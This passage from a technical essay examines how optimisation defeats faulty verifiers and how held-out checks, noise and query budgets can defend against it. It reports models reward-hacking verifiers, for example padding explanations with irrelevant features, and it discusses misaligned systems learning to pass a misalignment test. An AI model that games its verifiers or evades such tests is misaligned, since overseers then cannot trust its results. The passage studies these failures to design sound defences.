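Egashira and colleagues also tried using a perfect verifier for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten prevented most of the damage when accuracy would otherwise have levelled off, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it for half the steps. In most cases, the models kept triggering the fault but learned to do so in correct answers. As in the audits by Moya and colleagues, the improvement came from information that the faulty verifier couldn't supply.

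### A task with an exact answer key

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the quality of each response can be calculated exactly. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the data's destination, with 124,416 possible combinations.

Suppose the rules block any request that sends confidential data to an outside address. Those two features together guarantee a block regardless of the other eight, but neither is enough alone. A program can find every such minimal set by checking the combinations of features. An explanation's true score rises when it cites features in these sets and falls when it cites irrelevant ones.

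Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model against this exact score and against seven kinds of degraded verifier. Before training, the model's true score was 0.731. The table shows selected results after 150 training steps, with two figures where there were two runs.

| Verifier used in training | True score on new rules | Verifier's own score in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 0.932, 0.887 |
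| A language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 | 1.000 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 | 0.814 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 | 0.515, 0.346 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.641 | 0.456 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.714 | 1.000 |
| Checks only whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 | 1.000, 0.988 |

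Padding an explanation with irrelevant features could get it past the last verifier, because adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient. In the second run, the model went from citing about five features to between eight and nine. Its verifier score was almost perfect, but its explanations were less accurate than before training.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently. The model nearly always stated the right decision, so nearly every response got full marks. In 137 of the 150 steps, the rewards did not differ, so the model had nothing to learn from.

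Random noise was more harmful here than in the programming experiment. With a 15 percent error rate per feature, the model ended worse than it started. But a 15 percent chance of misreading each of ten features affects about 80 percent of responses, so the noise levels in the two experiments aren't comparable. The training method also matters. At the same noise level, an earlier version that didn't limit the size of updates ended at 0.083. An engineer therefore can't assume that 15 percent noise, for example, is harmless to an honest learner.

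Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues had measured each verifier's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations. In their main experiment, the loss in true score compared with exact training roughly followed

loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

where β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrated explanations and 0.77 for those that underrated them. They repeated the work with different software and models. The verifier that checked only sufficiency did some damage in all ten repeat runs, but the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. Overrating was again worse than underrating, though the values of β were much smaller. The formula is therefore more useful for comparing verifiers than for predicting the size of the loss.

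Egashira and colleagues also found that wrong acceptances were more harmful than wrong rejections. If engineers can't remove a verifier's errors, making it stricter may therefore work better than making it noisier.

### Noise and rationing in image classifiers

Researchers have tested noise more directly as a defence for image classifiers. An *adversarial example* is an image that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Such images resemble a world model's systematic errors in that the classifier would mislabel them whether or not anyone found them. Someone who cannot see inside the classifier has to look for them by submitting images and studying the answers.

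In 2021, two groups proposed adding a little random noise to every submitted image. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, tested eight search methods and reported that small noise could neutralise most of them with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, were more cautious. In their analysis, the benefit depends on *r*, the ratio of the defender's noise to the changes that the searcher makes between queries. The upper limit on the number of queries needed grows as

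(*r* + 0.71)²

The limit is about six times its noise-free value when the noise is as large as the searcher's changes, and about 65 times that value when the noise is five times as large as the changes. However, in one experiment where the noise was as large as the changes, a common search method still almost never failed.

Searchers can adjust to the noise, but they fail more often or need more queries. When Qin and colleagues made the searcher's changes larger, the failure rates of two methods on ImageNet rose from about 5 percent to 23 and 26 percent. A third method needed twice as many queries on average. The defender can't keep adding noise, because the classifier eventually starts mislabelling ordinary images.

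*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) avoids that loss of accuracy by changing only the confidence scores. It multiplies the classifier's raw scores by a random number before converting them to probabilities. If two classes have raw scores of 2 and 1, the first normally gets a probability of 73 percent. Multiplying both scores by 0.5 gives 62 percent, and multiplying both by 3 gives 95 percent. The first class has the higher probability each time, so the label doesn't change.

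Experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tested the defence against six search methods. It improved robustness against one of the strongest by up to 80 percent and made the search harder for searchers who averaged repeated answers.

However, it has no effect on searches that use only the label, which are slower but still work. According to Dashtbani and colleagues, the strongest methods need only dozens of queries with confidence scores and thousands with labels alone, so withholding the scores makes the search perhaps a hundred times longer. A limit of a few hundred queries would then stop many label-only searches, provided the searcher couldn't get round it with extra accounts.

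A verifier that answers only "pass" or "fail" already gives the less informative kind of feedback, so adding noise to its hidden scores would not help. These classifier results therefore support limiting the number of answers more than they support adding noise.

Some defences instead compare each query with earlier ones, because a searcher's queries tend to resemble one another more than ordinary users' queries. Qin and colleagues point out that storing and comparing a long history takes a lot of memory and computation. In a safety verifier, it would also be difficult to distinguish a searcher from an engineer who is honestly improving a braking controller, because both submit a long series of similar designs.

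### Robots trained against learned judges

In robotics, a verifier may be a neural network that watches a video of a robot and judges whether it completed its task. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 robot verifiers of all kinds and found little evidence about how they perform when a robot's control system, or policy, is optimised against them. Developers sometimes report how well their own verifier resists exploitation, but there is no shared benchmark for this. All the accuracy figures and training gains in the survey come from robot behaviour that nobody had selected to fool the verifier.

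Accuracy can change even without such selection. The GE-Sim 2.0 paper, which describes a video simulator for robot arms, tested one verifier on both generated and recorded videos of the same tasks. The verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between the two, which the paper attributes to visual errors in the generated videos.

Some robot verifiers have a margin of error calibrated on attempts with known outcomes. The margin is valid only if later attempts come from the same distribution. Training a policy against the verifier changes how the robot behaves, so the margin may no longer be valid. Wan and colleagues conclude that average accuracy may be enough for choosing training data or ranking policies, but a verifier used as a training reward or a safety gate must have no fault that a search can find.

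They propose measuring exploitation with a panel of other verifiers that the policy never trained against. Researchers would score the policy before and after training with both the training verifier and the panel, then calculate

panel's gain / training verifier's gain

If the training verifier's score rises from 0.40 to 0.90 and the panel's from 0.40 to 0.55, the ratio is 0.15/0.50 = 0.3, so only 30 percent of the apparent improvement shows up in the panel's score. A negative ratio would mean the panel's score fell while the verifier's rose.

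### What a direct test would measure

None of these experiments put a differentially private interface between a searcher and a world model used for verification, and Wan and colleagues describe no such experiment in their survey. The evidence from language models and image classifiers is therefore indirect.

Engineers could run a direct test with two driving simulators. A detailed simulator, with slippery stripes at wet crossings, would stand in for reality. The verifier would use a simpler simulator with the same friction everywhere. Because the engineers had planted this fault, they could count every error the verifier accepted, without a real crash.

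Searchers would submit controllers to a verifier that returns exact scores, scores with enough Gaussian noise to meet a stated ε and δ, or only pass or fail, with or without a pass budget. A control group would submit controllers without receiving feedback. If the control group's passing controllers were unsafe as often as those from the other searchers, then learning from the answers would not be leading searchers to more faults, and hiding the answers would not help.

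The main result would be the share of passing controllers that crash in the detailed simulator. The engineers would also need to count the good controllers that pass, since a verifier that approves almost nothing will approve few dangerous designs. If noise raised the average number of queries before the first accepted error from 200 to 2,000, but raised the number before the first good controller only from 100 to 150, that would be strong evidence for using noise. If both numbers rose tenfold, the noise would only have slowed the whole search.

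To separate the two kinds of error, the engineers would also run each passing controller on new scenarios from the verifier's simulator. Controllers that did much worse there would have overfitted the stored scenarios, an error that differential privacy should make less common. Those that failed only in the detailed simulator would have benefited from the missing stripes.

The engineers should repeat the test with searchers that already know wet paint is slippery. They would also need about 435 independent searches for each interface, counting only the first controller to pass in each search. That would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the unsafe share from 10 to 5 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level.

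## A secret second model consulted once before acceptance

Engineers can also keep a second world model, the *held-out model*, that the searcher never queries. The searcher works against the first model as before and submits a single winning proposal. The engineers then run that proposal through the held-out model and accept it only if it passes both models. Kaggle's private scores work similarly.

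For example, the controller that brakes late on the painted stripes would fail in a second simulator that gives wet paint its own friction value. The held-out model provides information that the first model's answers can't.

A check that runs only once can also take more time and resources. Wan and colleagues surveyed robot verifiers and found that verdicts become less credible as they take fewer resources and less effort to obtain. A detailed simulation that takes a week per controller is too slow to guide a search through thousands of controllers, but it would be practical as a final test.

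### Why one consultation needs no noise

Noise hides information that a searcher could use to choose its next proposal. The held-out model's verdict comes after the searcher's last choice, so adding noise would only make the verdict less reliable. In the earlier bound, 2<sup>*b*</sup> × β, the feedback *b* from the held-out model is zero, so the risk is β.

However, the winning proposal has already passed the first model, so β is the held-out model's error rate on unsafe proposals that the first model wrongly passed, not on unsafe proposals in general.

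### What has to stay secret

Hiding the held-out model's code isn't enough to keep its weaknesses secret. A searcher trained on the same recorded journeys may have absorbed the same gaps. A description of the model, such as "one friction value for each type of asphalt", reveals what it leaves out. If the searcher knows who built the model, it can study their other models for habits. A list of designs that the model has passed or rejected also reveals where it passes designs too easily, and a later AI system may have seen that list in training.

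Even if the second model is kept completely secret, each answer from the first is also evidence about the second if the two models share faults. Engineers can accidentally make this worse by correcting the first model whenever the two disagree. The first model will then come to resemble the second, and the next search against it will partly be a search against both.

Organisations that run AI benchmarks have similar problems with secrecy. The research institute Epoch AI built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, which received most of the problems and solutions. Epoch kept a holdout set hidden from OpenAI so that it could verify results independently. ARC Prize, which tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, has used two hidden sets. It runs commercial models on a semi-private set, so the puzzles have to be sent to the makers' servers. It keeps a fully private set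 for its Kaggle contest, where entries run without internet access. A held-out world model should work like the fully private set, receiving the proposal and returning only the verdict.

### The chance that both models are wrong

Consider the unsafe proposals that a searcher might submit. Let *a* be the fraction that the first model wrongly passes, and *b* the fraction that the second wrongly passes. (This *b* has nothing to do with bits of feedback.) The correlation between their errors is

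ρ = (Pr(both wrong) − *ab*) / √( *a*(1 − *a*) *b*(1 − *b*) )

Rearranging gives the chance that an unsafe proposal gets past both:

Pr(both wrong) = *ab* + ρ√( *a*(1 − *a*) *b*(1 − *b*) )

If both models have the same error rate *p*, this becomes *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*). Dividing by *p* gives the chance that the second model is wrong when the first already is:

Pr(second wrong, given first wrong) = *p* + ρ(1 − *p*)

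The second model behaves as if it copied the first model's verdict with probability ρ and otherwise judged independently. If both models have error rates of 1 percent and ρ = 0.3, the probability that the second model errs when the first does is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99 = 0.307, or about 31 percent. Without the correlation, it would be 1 percent.

The last column of the table is for the earlier searcher that proposed controllers at random. One in eleven of its passing controllers was unsafe. The column is calculated as if the held-out model passes every good controller.

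| Correlation between errors | Both pass an unsafe proposal | Second passes it, given that the first did | Unsafe share of accepted controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 51% | 4.8% |

Making both models more accurate hardly helps if the correlation stays the same. With error rates of 0.1 percent each and ρ = 0.3, the second model still passes 30 percent of the first one's errors. Far fewer unsafe proposals get past the first model, but a persistent searcher will keep trying until one does.

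The correlation also depends on which proposals the engineers use to measure it. A search may favour faults that are easy to find, and these may be the ones both models share. The most useful figure would come from auditing the proposals that win real searches to see which were unsafe.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers have long tried to make systems more reliable by using independently written programs. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a vote among the programs is supposed to mask each team's mistakes. The Airbus A310 used a stricter form for part of its wing controls. It ran two programs and disconnected the system if their outputs differed.

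Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides when to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time.

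Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 cases. A program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them too, although it failed on fewer than one case in a thousand overall. The figures for that pair imply a correlation of about 0.59 between their failures.

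Knight and Leveson traced some of the shared faults to gaps in the programmers' mathematics, and did not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had already tested. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when rounding matters. Others overlooked one of the two ways three points can form a straight line. Two teams that build road simulators could overlook wet paint for the same kind of reason, even if they had never met.

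In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined 23 language models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

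Redundancy still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times, and 68 percent of possible trios never failed. A correlated second check can therefore be well worth having, as long as nobody treats the product of the two error rates as the risk.

### Shared errors among language models

If the held-out model is itself a trained network, its errors may be correlated with the first model's, as recent measurements on language models suggest. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On three datasets, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, 0.35 and 0.33. On the first dataset, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if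 their errors were independent.

Kohli converts the correlation into an effective number of independent votes. For *k* models, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 count as only 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. An engineer who replaced one held-out model with a panel of ten would therefore get much less than ten independent votes.

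Choosing a second model from a different developer somewhat reduces shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

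Better models may also be less independent of each other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

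Predictions about the world may be even more strongly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, while separate research on human forecasters typically finds 0.1 to 0.3. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

None of these experiments measured world models used for verification, so a correlation of 0.3 is only a plausible guess for such models. A simulator built from physical equations might share few faults with one trained on video, while two networks trained on the same journeys might share most of their faults.

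Engineers could look for a second model that is less likely to share the first's errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well a compression program could use one model's text to shorten another's, after allowing for how often each character appeared. This measure needs no access to a model's internals. The excess of shared wrong answers fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the most different, which is still above the chance level of 0. Differences in the meaning of the text showed no such pattern.

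### When training targets the shared errors

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues trained language models against ensembles of reward models, which predict how people would rate a language model's responses. Ensembles worked better when their members had been pretrained separately than when they differed only in the final stage of training. Even so, the language models learned to exploit errors that all the members shared.

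Those language models trained against every member of the ensemble, so none was held out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to the held-out scheme. It trained models against one verifier, which graded responses on a list of criteria, and then scored the responses with a separate panel. With the stronger of two training verifiers, the panel rejected 15 to 21 percent of the criteria that the verifier had newly credited on medical questions and 19 to 28 percent on science questions. A second check can evidently catch many of the errors that training exploits, but the experiment doesn't show how many the panel also missed.

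### What a rejection reveals

When the held-out model rejects a proposal, the searcher learns that the two models disagree about it. A searcher that knows the controller relied on slippery stripes can infer that the second model probably represents the stripes correctly. Submitting another late-braking controller would then be pointless, but a controller that exploits a different fault might pass.

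Suppose the searcher has only accepted errors to offer, each based on a different fault, and the held-out model wrongly passes each with a probability of 31 percent. The chance that at least one of *n* tries gets through is

1 − 0.69<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance of success is 52 percent with two tries and 84 percent with five. If the models' errors were independent, five tries would succeed only 5 percent of the time. Even these figures rest on the assumption that the searcher learns nothing from a failure except that it must try another fault.

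A searcher that draws its proposals at random is less worrying. Some of its proposals are good controllers, and the first to pass both models is probably one of them. Retrying makes it more likely that the engineers accept something, but the share of accepted controllers that are unsafe stays at 3 percent.

### Stopping, replacing or rationing

The engineers need to decide before the search what to do after a rejection. The table shows the chance that an error the first model accepted is also accepted by a held-out model, when the searcher has only such errors and can offer up to five. This assumes that the held-out models' errors are unrelated except through the first model.

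| Rule after a rejection | If each held-out model passes 1% of the first model's errors | If each passes 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1% | 31% |
| Allow three consultations in total | 3% | 67% |
| Allow five consultations in total | 5% | 84% |
| Replace the held-out model each time | 5% | 84% |
| Add a new held-out model each time and keep the old ones | 1% | 40% |

Stopping is the safest rule, but it ends the project if the held-out model wrongly rejects a good controller. The engineers may then be tempted to decide the rejection was a mistake and try again.

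Replacing the model after a rejection prevents the searcher from using what it learned from that rejection. The searcher can still get lucky, though, because each new model might have a fault that lets a bad proposal pass. Keeping the old models as extra checks works better, since a proposal then has to pass all of them. However, engineers would soon run out of different models, and a larger collection would also reject more good controllers.

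Rationing works like a pass budget in which the searcher can continue only after a failure. It is reasonable if the models' errors are nearly independent. At 31 percent, even one consultation may be too many for a serious hazard. The ration must cover all copies and later versions of the searcher, and the engineers should give no explanation with a rejection.

The engineers can make more use of a rejection than the searcher should. They can audit the rejected controller to find out which model was wrong. If it was the first model, they can correct it and start a new search. The correction carries some information from the held-out model into the first one, so a new held-out model would be safer for the next final check.

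### Keeping a misalignment test for the end

Developers training an AI system face the same choice if they have a test for misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals they didn't intend. They can use the test during training to penalise systems that fail, or save it for the finished system. Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues for saving it.

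In MacDermott's example, a developer has a list of training ideas, only 10 percent of which produce an aligned system. The test passes 90 percent of aligned systems and 10 percent of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned system is enough to make it pass. If the developer trains against the test, MacDermott expects misaligned systems to learn to pass it, so a system that passes still has only about a 10 percent chance of being aligned.

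Now suppose the developer picks an idea at random, trains a system without using the test, and discards the system if it fails the test at the end. Of every 100 systems, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass. The first system to pass therefore has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, and getting one takes between five and six training runs on average. Repeated random draws don't weaken the test, for the same reason that retries don't raise the unsafe share for a searcher that proposes at random.

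MacDermott acknowledges that real developers use earlier results to choose what to try next. This weakens the argument, though he considers it much milder than training on the test directly. He also accepts that the method achieves little if alignment is rare and the test is poor. If 1 percent of systems are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a system that passes has a 2 percent chance of being aligned.

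A reply on the same forum, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, makes the best objection. By Bayes' rule, for any method of training,

odds of alignment after passing = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned system passes / chance that a misaligned one passes)

Training on the test may ruin the ratio on the right, but it may also improve the odds before the test, for instance by encouraging good behaviour before the system is capable enough to deceive anyone. If it raised the share of aligned systems from 10 to 60 percent and made the test useless, the developer would have a 60 percent chance of alignment instead of 50. Discarding finished systems is also expensive, so a developer who can afford only one or two training runs may care more about the first attempt than about the test.

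The reply also disputes that the draws are independent. The same community produces all the ideas, so one failure is evidence that the others are bad too. In the braking example, suppose the engineers think it equally likely that nine in ten of the searcher's winning controllers are safe, or that none are. The held-out model passes every safe controller and 31 percent of unsafe ones. If it passes the first winner, there is a 27 percent chance that the controller is unsafe. If it rejects the first and passes the second, there is a 78 percent chance that the second is unsafe, because the rejection raises the probability that none of the winners are safe from 50 to about 91 percent.

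MacDermott's calculation is correct for random draws, and the reply is correct that a better starting point can outweigh a weaker test. But a developer who has trained on the only available test can't tell whether training produced more aligned systems or only systems that pass. To find out, the developer needs a second test that wasn't used in training and is unlikely to share the first one's errors.
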